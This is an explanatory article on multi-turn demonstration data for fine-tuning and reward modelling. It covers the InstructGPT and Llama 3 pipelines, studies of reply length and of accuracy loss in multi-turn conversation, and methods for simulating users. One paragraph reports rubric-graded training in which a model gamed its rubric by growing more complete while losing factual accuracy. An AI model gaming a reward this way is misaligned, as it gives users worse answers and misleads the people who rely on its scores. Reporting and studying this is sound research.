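# Multi-turn demonstration data for supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling

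## What demonstration data is and where it enters training

Demonstration data are example conversations in which the assistant's replies show a language model how it should answer. Developers use them to turn a general text predictor into an assistant by continuing its training on the examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes similar replies more probable. An example may be a single request and answer or a multi-turn conversation, in which the user replies at least once with a follow-up question, a correction or a change of plan. People wrote most early demonstrations by hand, but as of 2026 language models write most of them, and people spend more of their time on prompts, judgments and the hardest tasks.

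### From continuing text to answering requests

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with more questions about capitals, because that extends the pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same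 base model further, gave the name and the dates of both terms in two sentences and stopped.

None of this output is a fault by the standard of pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say the problem arises because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Prompting partly closes the gap. GPT-3, their pretrained model, answered noticeably better when they put well-chosen worked examples before each request. But human judges still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 with those examples 71% of the time, and to GPT-3 without them 85% of the time.

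### The basic terms in one conversation

Suppose a user is going away for two weeks and asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive. The assistant recommends feeding it and putting it in the fridge. The user replies that the fridge has just broken. Each of these three messages is a turn. The context for the assistant's next reply is everything that precedes it, which includes all three messages and any standing instructions from the developer.

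An annotator, a person paid to write or judge such text, now writes the reply. It explains how to spread the starter thinly on baking paper, let it dry, store the flakes in a jar and revive them later with flour and water. The context and this reply together form a demonstration. The reply has to fit the whole conversation, including the two weeks in the first message and the broken fridge in the third. Cold storage would have been a good answer to the first message, but the user can't use it without a working fridge.

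Suppose next that a model produces two replies to the same context, one describing drying and the other suggesting leaving the jar on the counter. The annotator marks the drying reply as better, and that judgment is a comparison. Developers use many comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a context and a reply and returns a score that predicts human judgment. The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing replies that assigns probabilities to the possible replies in any context. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. For a chat model, one whole reply usually counts as one action.

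The model receives the conversation as a single string of tokens. As Lambert explains, a piece of code called a chat template labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant) and puts special markers around it. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there until it produces an end marker. A model has to be trained to follow this format. In an exercise that accompanies the textbook, a base model with about a billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of SFT on a small demonstration set, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

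### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT in three steps, with about 40 contractors as annotators. The method is dated, but it separates the different kinds of data unusually clearly, so it is useful for seeing what demonstrations contribute.

In the first step, annotators wrote the reply they would want to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies to produce the SFT model. In the second step, models produced several replies to each prompt, annotators ranked them from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the third step, which used no new human labels, the SFT model became the starting policy for reinforcement learning. The policy replied to prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for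 drifting too far from the SFT model.

| Step | What annotators supplied for each prompt | Training prompts | Written by annotators | Submitted by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One written reply | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 model replies | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The three totals all count prompts, but they are less comparable than they look. The SFT total overstates the variety of the data, because annotators wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from each by sampling different sets of examples. The reward-model total understates the amount of training data. A ranking of four replies contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to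 1.2 million pairs.

Annotators wrote the first prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which handled them badly. After OpenAI released an early model trained on the resulting demonstrations, customers began sending it the kind of request needed for the later steps.

SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning each need different data. SFT raises the probability of particular tokens, so it needs finished text to copy, which someone has to write. A reward model needs both good and bad replies to learn what separates them, and the most useful bad replies are those the current model actually produces. Ranking replies is also less work than writing them. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts because the policy generates its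 own replies and the reward model scores them. Labels collected in advance would be of little use because the replies change as the policy does.

Demonstrations nevertheless affect every step. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model with a different output layer, most of the replies that annotators ranked came from SFT models, and the policy started from SFT weights. A weakness in the demonstrations can therefore affect which replies annotators later compare.

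In human evaluations by Ouyang and colleagues, the SFT model, trained on demonstrations alone, did better than GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, but the final InstructGPT model beat the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. The content of the examples also mattered a good deal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. Those versions won only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively, against the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted text generated or ideas suggested. The test suited the SFT model, because the test prompts came from the same source as part of its training data. The comparison is good evidence that demonstrations should resemble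 the intended use, but weaker evidence about how many are enough.

Multi-turn conversation was a small part of InstructGPT's training. Chat made up 8.4% of the customer prompts that annotators sorted by use, and a typical chat prompt was a text transcript for the model to continue. Each reinforcement learning episode consisted of one prompt and one scored reply. InstructGPT therefore got some practice at reading earlier turns, but none at continuing a conversation that its own replies had shaped.

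### Demonstrations, logged chats, comparisons and rubrics

A logged chat can look just like a demonstration, but nobody has judged its replies fit to imitate. A log shows what users ask and what some model answered, including its mistakes, and training on it unchanged would teach those mistakes too. InstructGPT's developers took prompts from customer logs and had annotators write new replies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model released in November 2026, describes a similar approach. Its developers filtered user requests from WildChat, a public collection of logged chatbot conversations, and added constraints for the model to follow, but did not take the answers from the log. A logged reply can become a demonstration only after someone has checked it and, where necessary, corrected it.

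A comparison shows only how one reply ranks against another. In the sourdough case, it shows that the drying reply was better than the counter reply, but not whether the drying instructions were any good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. Reusing chosen replies as demonstrations without a further check is therefore risky. However, comparisons have the advantage of including replies to avoid, which demonstrations lack. SFT pushes the model towards one specific text, token by token, while training on comparisons works on whole replies and can push the model away from the worse one.

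A rubric expresses the judgment as a written list of criteria. For the broken fridge, the list might require a method that works at room temperature for two weeks, an explanation of how to revive the starter, and no mention of refrigeration. It contains no model answer, and a grader can apply it to any reply, including ones nobody anticipated. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the verifiable reward, which checks a reply against a known answer or a set of software tests, as a rubric with a single criterion. Reflection AI used about 22 criteria per prompt on average for one set of writing, planning and editing tasks, and gave a reward only when a reply met every required criterion.

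A rubric's weakness is what it leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs on medical and science questions in which graders with a rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without one preferred the original model. The trained model had become more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. A well-made demonstration gives some protection against this because it shows tone, proportion and what to leave out, even if nobody thought to list them. The protection is limited because a single reply shows only one acceptable answer and gives little hint of which features were essential.

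### How the pipeline had changed by 2026

The largest change is in who writes the demonstrations. Lambert judges that model-written data has largely replaced human-written data for SFT, because strong models now produce better replies at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have also grown. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, most of them synthetic. The shift from human to model data is less complete for preference comparisons, where leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

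Whether a model needs a million demonstrations depends on what they are meant to teach. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style, so a small set of demonstrations should be enough. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style but rejects the wider conclusion that post-training is superficial, pointing to base models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics and then score higher on a broad range of reasoning tests. The objection is fair, but because those gains came from reinforcement learning, they don't show that more demonstrations would have had the same effect.

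The later steps have multiplied. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 discussion between Lambert and a former colleague at the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the recipes changed. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of training a reward model, using it to select the best of several sampled replies, fine-tuning on the selected replies and then applying DPO. Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process in 2025, DPO began to drop out of the leading recipes. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

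Rewards now come from several sources at once. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback, verifiable checks and rubrics, and Beam's developers used all three. They regularly collected new human ratings and comparisons to calibrate a reward model for open-ended conversation, and used programs or rubric graders elsewhere.

In recipes of this kind, demonstrations often introduce a behaviour that reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Beam's early checkpoint rarely declined a question it could not answer, so there were very few abstentions to reward. Reflection AI therefore built an SFT set of about two-thirds abstentions and one-third correct answers. It sampled the replies from an earlier version of Beam, 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort, because models differ in which questions they can answer. An outside expert could have answered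 the questions but would not have known which ones Beam could answer, and so could not have written the demonstrations.

Demonstration data and reinforcement learning data have become similar, as in Beam's multi-turn data. The developers generated conversations in which a simulated user sets a standing instruction, triggers a conditional one or replaces an earlier one, and divided them into two sets with no overlap. In the SFT set, each conversation history comes with a successful final reply for the model to imitate. In the reinforcement learning set, the policy writes the final reply, and a grader rewards it only if it satisfies every instruction still in force.

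## How a long, detailed demonstration differs from an ordinary chatbot reply

Many fluent replies would fail a grader as strict as Beam's. A demonstration has to pass such a grader, and every part of it has to be worth copying, because a model trained on it also learns any padding it contains.

### Two replies to the same request

Suppose a user is organising three talks at a public library. In the first message, the user explains that the room is free from 18:00 and everyone must be out by 20:00. Each speaker gets 20 minutes plus 5 for questions, there should be a break, and one speaker, Amina, can't arrive before 18:45. The assistant proposes Ben at 18:20, a 15-minute break, Amina at 19:00 and Carla at 19:25, with the last ten minutes for clearing up. The user then replies that Carla has to leave by 19:15 and Amina would like 30 minutes if there's room, and asks for a new version to paste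 into an email.

An ordinary chatbot might answer like this:

> Great, happy to update that for you! Here's a revised schedule that works for everyone:
>
> - 18:15 Welcome
> - 18:20 Carla
> - 18:45 Ben
> - 19:10 Break
> - 19:25 Amina (30 minutes plus questions)
> - 20:00 Close
>
> Don't forget to test the microphone, put out some water for the speakers and thank everyone for coming. Let me know if you'd like help with publicity!

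The reply is passable. Carla can leave on time, Amina has her half hour and there is still a break. But the questions after Amina's talk end at 20:00, when the room should already be empty, so the new schedule meets the request in the second message by breaking a requirement from the first. The user may not notice until the evening itself.

A full demonstration for the same context might read:

> Amina can have 30 minutes, but only if the break shrinks from 15 minutes to 5. Here is that version for your email:
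>
> - 18:00 Set-up
> - 18:15 Welcome
> - 18:20 Carla
> - 18:45 Ben
> - 19:10 Break
> - 19:15 Amina (30 minutes, then questions)
> - 19:50 Clear up
> - 20:00 Everyone out
>
> Carla now finishes at 18:45, so she can still leave on time if you start late. I've assumed ten minutes is enough for clearing up, but it's worth checking with the library. If you'd rather keep the longer break, Amina could start at 19:25 and have 20 minutes as before.

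This schedule meets every constraint from both messages, including Amina's arrival time and the hour for leaving, which the user didn't repeat. It opens with the trade-off, the one thing the user has to decide, and ends with the steps to take if the user prefers the other option. The assistant says that it guessed the one fact it couldn't know. The schedule drops the greeting, the microphone and the offer of publicity. It is nearly 100 words long, compared with nearly 60, and the user can act on almost all of it.

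The arithmetic behind the opening sentence doesn't appear. The three talks with questions take 85 minutes, and set-up, welcome and clearing up take another 30, which leaves 5 of the 120 for a break. Demonstrations now often include this kind of working. For a model that reasons before it answers, the sums would go in a separate reasoning section before the reply. A demonstration may also contain tool calls, which are structured requests that a program carries out. Here the assistant could look up the library's rules instead of guessing. Reasoning and tool use already made up 21% of the SFT examples for Llama 3 in 2024.

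### Early demonstrations were short

Most of the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT were much shorter than the library example. Ouyang and colleagues report that replies averaged 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. A few very long replies raised these averages. The median was 18 tokens for contractors' prompts, about the length of an ordinary sentence, and 39 for customers' prompts.

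Contractor prompts were long, though, averaging 437 tokens, partly because some included worked examples. When those examples were tweets labelled "Positive" or "Negative", the reply could be a single word.

In Meta's SFT data for Llama 3, the final reply averaged 310 tokens, about seven times the combined InstructGPT average of 43. The ratio is rough because Meta and OpenAI split text into tokens differently. The average example had 4.7 turns, with 536 tokens of conversation before the final reply. Reply length varied by task, averaging 173 tokens for exam-like questions and 375 for code.

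| Data | Where the replies came from | Mean reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations, contractor prompts | Annotators wrote them | 38 |
| InstructGPT demonstrations, customer prompts | Annotators wrote them | 88 |
| Llama 3 SFT data | Mostly models, with a small human-curated share | 310 |
| Llama 3 comparisons | Models, for annotators to compare | 284 |

The 284 tokens in the Llama 3 comparisons measure how much Meta's models tended to write, in rejected replies as well as chosen ones. These comparisons are easy to mistake for demonstrations because the lengths are so similar. The same caution applies to Meta's comparison table for Llama 2.

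Many of the SFT replies were the highest-scoring of 10 to 30 samples, and reward models often give longer replies higher scores, so even the figure of 310 tokens doesn't show how long anybody thought a good answer should be. The InstructGPT figures at least measure how much a person chose to write.

### Whether longer demonstrations make better models

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested one of the simplest possible selection rules, keeping the longest responses. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B only on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 model-written instruction and response pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had chosen and partly written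 by hand. The models then answered 1,030 new instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers in pairs.

The model trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of pairs, lost in 28.3%, and tied in the rest. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated most of the winning model's training examples only 3.5 out of 5.

Language models used as judges may simply like long answers, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks:

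- They stopped the two rival Alpaca models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the lengths similar. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.
- They asked people to compare it with the model trained on all of Alpaca and to ignore length. It won 71% of 425 judgments.
- They doubled the maximum answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following. Its answers grew by more than a third, and its win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%.

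These checks make it unlikely that the judges were merely rewarding length at test time, but they are much weaker evidence that length made the training data good. LIMA's examples were more than twice as long as the examples that beat them. When GPT-3.5-Turbo criticised and rewrote the 1,000 long responses, the AlpacaEval win rate almost doubled, from 3.16% to 6.00%, while the trained model's answers became slightly shorter. The result also varied with the base model. On the larger Llama-2-13B, training on LIMA gave a higher win rate than training on the unrevised long responses, 5.64% against 4.80%. Zhao and colleagues say that length alone is not sufficient.

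Keeping only the longest responses may work partly because it selects a kind of task. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives two examples from FLAN, the collection that did poorly against InstructGPT's demonstrations. In one, the task is to write a positive restaurant-style review on Yelp, and the answer is a whole review. In the other, the task is to identify the sentiment of a long review, and the answer is the word "positive". Selecting by response length will keep the first example and discard the second. If Alpaca has a similar mixture, its longest thousand responses contain more of the open-ended writing that people want from an assistant, and that alone could explain some of the gain.

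Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's evaluators that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling and does not repeat information from the question. This guidance was for judging finished models, so it can't explain why the demonstrations were short. It also conflicts with the Alpaca result less than the paper's title suggests, because "long" in that setting means a full answer instead of a fragment. In one of the length-matched tests, a Mistral-7B model trained on the longest thousand examples averaged 184 tokens per answer, well below the average SFT reply for Llama 3.

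More recent work finds no general benefit from length. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) compares several SFT methods. On two of its datasets, the models that wrote more were generally more accurate, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped. Elsewhere, long outputs often came from rambling, repetition or imitation of a dataset's style. Imitation is a particular problem for reasoning demonstrations, because a model can copy the style of a long monologue without reasoning any better.

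*InstructReplay* (2026) examines models after fine-tuning on new facts. The fine-tuned models failed least often on questions the original model had answered correctly when their answers stayed within 25% of the original length. They failed more often when their answers became much shorter or much longer. The change in length may be a symptom of damage rather than its cause, but developers can still use it as a warning.

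Some developers now tune length directly. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes building preference datasets with different token limits for its Instruct model. The developers took the best checkpoint at each limit, then chose among those by reading outputs and weighing performance against length. All this gives someone writing a demonstration little reason to aim for a word count. The library reply needed about 100 words because the user had a choice to make. If the user had asked only for the break time, two or three words would have been enough.

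### What only several turns can show

A single request and answer can teach completeness, tone and honesty about uncertainty, but not what to do with an earlier exchange, because there isn't one. Continuing the library conversation could show at least six skills that depend on earlier exchanges.

| Skill | How a demonstration could show it | What a weaker reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an instruction forward | Amina still speaks after 18:45, though the user said so only once | Follows the newest message and drops older limits |
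| Resolving a reference back | The user writes "swap those two", and the assistant swaps the right speakers | Swaps the wrong pair, or asks when the meaning is clear |
| Applying a correction | Carla's new time replaces the old one everywhere | Mixes the old and new versions |
| Ignoring a withdrawn idea | The user considers moving to Sunday and decides against it, and the plan stays as it was | Lets Sunday back into the schedule |
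| Asking for what is missing | The user hasn't given a finishing time, so the assistant asks for it | Invents a time and plans around it |
| Recovering from a mistake | The assistant admits that its earlier schedule overran and repairs it | Defends the schedule or patches one line |

*A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) lists several of the same difficulties, including errors that carry over from turn to turn, missed links to earlier messages, and failure to grasp what a user has left unsaid. Recovering from a mistake is the most awkward skill to demonstrate, because the context has to contain a bad assistant reply but training mustn't teach the model to write one.

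### What happens when a request arrives in pieces

Models have been much worse at these skills than single-message tests suggest. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the same tasks in one message and spread over several. In one task, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. The answer is five hours, but a model that works from the rate and target before the user mentions the melting will get three.

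GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece of information per turn and choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation. The six tasks were Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, table captions, and summaries, each with 90 to 120 instructions. Ten runs of every combination produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Laban and colleagues found that models' performance fell by 39% on average when a request arrived in pieces over several messages. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The scoring even favoured the split version, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and only its best attempt counted, according to the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

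Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). The good runs became about 16% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The same model could therefore succeed or fail on the same request depending on how the conversation went.

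Laban and colleagues trace this to models answering too early. A model guesses the missing details, produces a complete solution, and then relies on that solution when the real details arrive. It also gives too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A full answer to an incomplete request can therefore harm the rest of the conversation, an effect that single-turn studies of length can't detect.

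Simple fixes helped only a little. Repeating all earlier user messages at every turn recovered 15 to 20% of the loss, and telling the model in advance to expect an incomplete request added about one percentage point. Even with the temperature (which controls randomness in sampling) set to zero, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points.

The 39% loss comes from a stress test and isn't an estimate of the loss in ordinary use. The simulated user states the goal at the start and eventually supplies everything, whereas real users change their minds and give up, so the researchers expect real conversations to go worse. But they concede that splitting a request into minimal pieces may be unnaturally harsh. All six tasks have analytical solutions, so the experiment doesn't cover creative writing or advice.

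Newer models have improved somewhat. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, accuracy still fell by up to 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python (The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*).

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Average accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% with several. The drop varied widely by task. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on those queries, which suggests that the test itself may partly limit scores. The study scored only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best attempt. It didn't include the strongest models of late 2026,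 so it doesn't show how well those would do.

Models make more errors after a user proposes a change to the task, whether the user then accepts or rejects it. In one example, a user buying four bags of something proposes two instead, then makes a decision. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 49.9% when the user accepted such a change and to 47.4% when the user rejected it, even though a rejected change leaves the task as it was. Even two harmless clarifying questions from the user lowered it to 51.0%. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or outdated detail, which suggests that models treat anything mentioned as still in effect. A demonstration in which the user drops an idea and the assistant carries on correctly would address this.

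The loss can also be much smaller. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split questions that require several facts across several messages and had ten models answer them using document search. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages and by 16.3% when it used only the latest.

Models do well on the same tasks when given them in one message, so they must have the ability in some form. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user intends rather than lack the skill. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide good evidence that training can bring the skill out. They turned maths problems into multi-turn demonstrations in which the assistant holds off answering while information is missing.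 In early replies the assistant waits for more information, and in later ones it asks for a specific detail after a judge model has confirmed that the detail is missing and necessary. The wording varies so that the model doesn't memorise a phrase. The final reply is a correct answer that the model itself gave when it received the whole problem in a single message.

SFT on these conversations taught the models to wait, but they waited too often, even though every training conversation ended with a full answer. The researchers then trained each model to match, in conversation, the output probabilities it had when it saw the whole problem at once. After this second stage, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message accuracy in maths.

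## Choosing the prompts and building the later turns

The maths problems in *Found in Conversation* had known answers and facts that could be split neatly across messages. Most requests to a general assistant have neither, so a developer needs realistic first prompts and a way to produce the user's later messages. The prompts need to cover the different kinds of request, and the later messages need to give the assistant a reason to refer back to earlier ones, or they only make the conversation longer.

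### Where first prompts come from

For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to write three kinds of prompt:

- For a plain prompt, the annotator invented any task, as long as the tasks stayed varied.
- For a few-shot prompt, the annotator wrote an instruction together with several example queries and answers.
- For a user-based prompt, the annotator started from a use that someone had described when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software call its models.

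Plain prompts can cover tasks that no customer has sent yet, but only those the annotators can think of. Few-shot prompts make the task very clear, but few people give a chatbot worked examples. User-based prompts start from an applicant's real purpose, although the annotator still has to guess how the applicant would word the request.

Customer prompts provide real wording in place of that guess. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and left out requests from products already running on the API. The prompts therefore probably reflect experimentation more than the use of finished products. A recurring notice in the Playground told customers that OpenAI might train on their data. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

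The researchers then cleaned the customer prompts by dropping any that shared a long opening with another prompt. This removes many copies of a template but misses copies whose variable part comes first. They kept at most 200 prompts per user so that no single customer would dominate the data. They also put all of a user's prompts into the same split (training, validation or test), because one person's requests often resemble each other and testing on near-copies of training prompts would overstate the model's performance. Finally, they filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

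A developer without customers can use public logs. WildChat, the source of some of Beam's data, includes 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). That study trained a model called UserLM to imitate the users. The study split users 90/5/5 within each country, so the test users did not appear in the training data but came from a similar mix of countries.

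The mix of tasks depends on which log the prompts come from. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that 33.5% of WildChat conversations include a request for information, compared with 57.8% in ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Logs also become outdated, because people ask for what they expect the models available at the time to be able to do.

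Volunteers can also write prompts, and finding enough of them may be the easy part. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public project with over 13,500 contributors.

 

Contributors to OpenAssistant Conversations wrote so many opening prompts that the project used a lottery to choose which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got past their first message. The project asked for questions that reflect real needs, but it also told contributors not to leave in typos or grammatical errors, which real users often make. The contributors weren't typical users either, since 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26.

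### Ways to produce the later turns

In the simplest arrangement, one person writes both sides of the conversation. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT in 2022. Its trainers played both the user and the assistant, and looked at model-written suggestions as they composed the assistant's replies. A single writer can plan a difficulty in advance, such as a constraint in the first message that matters again in the fourth. But the writer always knows what the user means, so real misunderstandings are rare.

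Two people who take turns writing a conversation can misunderstand each other. The developer also has to pay both, and each spends time waiting for the other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) judge in *Parrot*, a study of multi-turn training data, that manual annotation becomes unaffordable as the number of turns grows.

For one test set, annotators wrote six further user messages for each of 80 two-turn conversations. Writing user messages in advance is cheaper than live conversation, but *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises tests built this way as unnatural and shallow, since the user can't react to what the assistant has just said.

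When a person talks to a model, the model writes half the text and the person reacts to its actual mistakes. The user's turns are most realistic when the person has a real need, as in WildChat, but someone still has to check or rewrite the model's replies. Natural conversations also tend to be short. Sun and colleagues found that about 60% of ShareGPT conversations had three turns or fewer.

The remaining methods are having volunteers extend a tree of messages, having a user simulator continue the conversation, and adding new turns before an existing prompt. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each method works, not results from a single experiment.

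| Method | Cost | Realism of the user | Risk of drifting off the task | Control over difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person writes both sides | High | Limited, as the writer knows what the user means | Low | High |
| Two people alternate | Highest | Good | Moderate | Moderate |
| A person talks to a model | Moderate | Best when the need is real | Moderate | Low in logs, higher with briefed annotators |
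| Volunteers extend a tree | Low pay, much moderation | Good for each message, weaker across turns | Moderate | Low |
| A user simulator continues | Low | Often poor | High in long conversations | High with a plan |
| Turns go before an existing prompt | Lowest | Real last message, artificial history | Low | Low |

### OpenAssistant's message trees

Kilcher and colleagues divided the work into single messages, so a volunteer who left after one contribution did little harm to the project. The messages form trees, each starting from one prompt. Some volunteers reply to the prompt as the assistant, others answer those replies as the user, and the tree branches wherever a message has more than one reply. Any path down from the first prompt is a complete conversation. Volunteers playing the user could ask for clarification, change what they wanted, ask a further question or change the direction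 of the conversation.

The published settings allow two assistant replies to each user message and one user reply to each assistant message, with a target of nine messages per tree. A tree that fills evenly reaches nine with one prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each reply, and two replies to each follow-up, so each path has only two user turns. The project finished 10,968 trees containing 92,365 messages.

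Branching produces several replies to the same context, and volunteers can rank them. It can also make a conversation less continuous, because the person who writes the second user message may not have asked the first question and so may not know what the first person wanted.

### Beam's simulated conversations

Reflection AI wanted realistic conversations on open-ended subjects, from finance to casual chat, and built them in four steps:

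1. The developers filtered WildChat heavily, using requests from as late as August 2025.
2. They allowed at most three identical prompts per cluster, because WildChat contains groups of conversations that use nearly the same template.
3. They generated conversations of 1 to 32 turns, with a simulator playing the user.
4. They cut each conversation at the first reply that repeated an earlier one word for word, or at the first follow-up message that a judge model considered unnecessary.

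If a conversation stalls at turn 12, the first 11 turns may still be good demonstrations, so cutting it there wastes less data than discarding it. These conversations made up 15.1% of the SFT examples and 24.5% of the tokens for the specialist model that Reflection AI trained on conversation and safety.

An unscripted simulator may never test whether the assistant remembers an instruction. For the separate set on changing instructions, the developers therefore wrote templates that fix when each change happens, and they recorded which instructions still applied at the end. That set supplied 2.8% of the examples.

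### TurnWiseData's backwards construction

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, avoid live simulation altogether. Their method, TurnWiseData, starts with the last user message and builds a history in front of it:

1. The researchers randomly pick a seed prompt from the WildChat portion of the Olmo 3 SFT data. If it comes from a longer conversation, they take only the first message. They exclude prompts of fewer than 15 characters.
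2. GPT-4.1 writes additional user messages, each from the seed prompt alone. They are either related questions or paraphrases of the seed.
3. The researchers stack these messages and put the seed prompt last, for a total of two to eight user turns.
4. A model writes the assistant's replies.

For the seed prompt "Suggest a name for my bakery", related questions might be "What makes a shop name memorable?" and "How do I check that nobody else has registered a name?" Paraphrases would be the same request in different words. The researchers drew these two patterns from reading more than 200 real conversations, in which users either kept working towards one result or explored a subject.

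Each user message depends only on the seed, so the conversation can't drift further from it with every turn. Keeping the seed at the end also preserves any existing preference pair for that prompt. However, the user never responds to anything the assistant wrote. A paraphrase can represent a dissatisfied user, but it can't express a specific complaint, such as that the third suggestion was too long. The final request also makes sense by itself, so the assistant can often answer it well without reading the history.

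In self-talk, the study's comparison method, a model plays the user and amends instructions, asks for clarification or builds on new information. Although these messages respond to the assistant's replies, Graf and colleagues got better multi-turn results from fine-tuning on TurnWiseData alone than on the same number of conversations from a mixture of TurnWiseData and self-talk.

### Simulated users are too easy to talk to

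*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took about 1,000 real conversations from the public logs WildChat and LMSYS and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when instructed to act as a human user. With a detailed persona suited to the task, it wrote 2,102 and disclosed even more about its invented life. The prompted simulators also gave much more positive feedback than real users did.

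*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds the same problem in customer service. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real customer gives a first name and asks for help with a return. An assistant trained on the simulated messages gets little practice at working out what information is missing.

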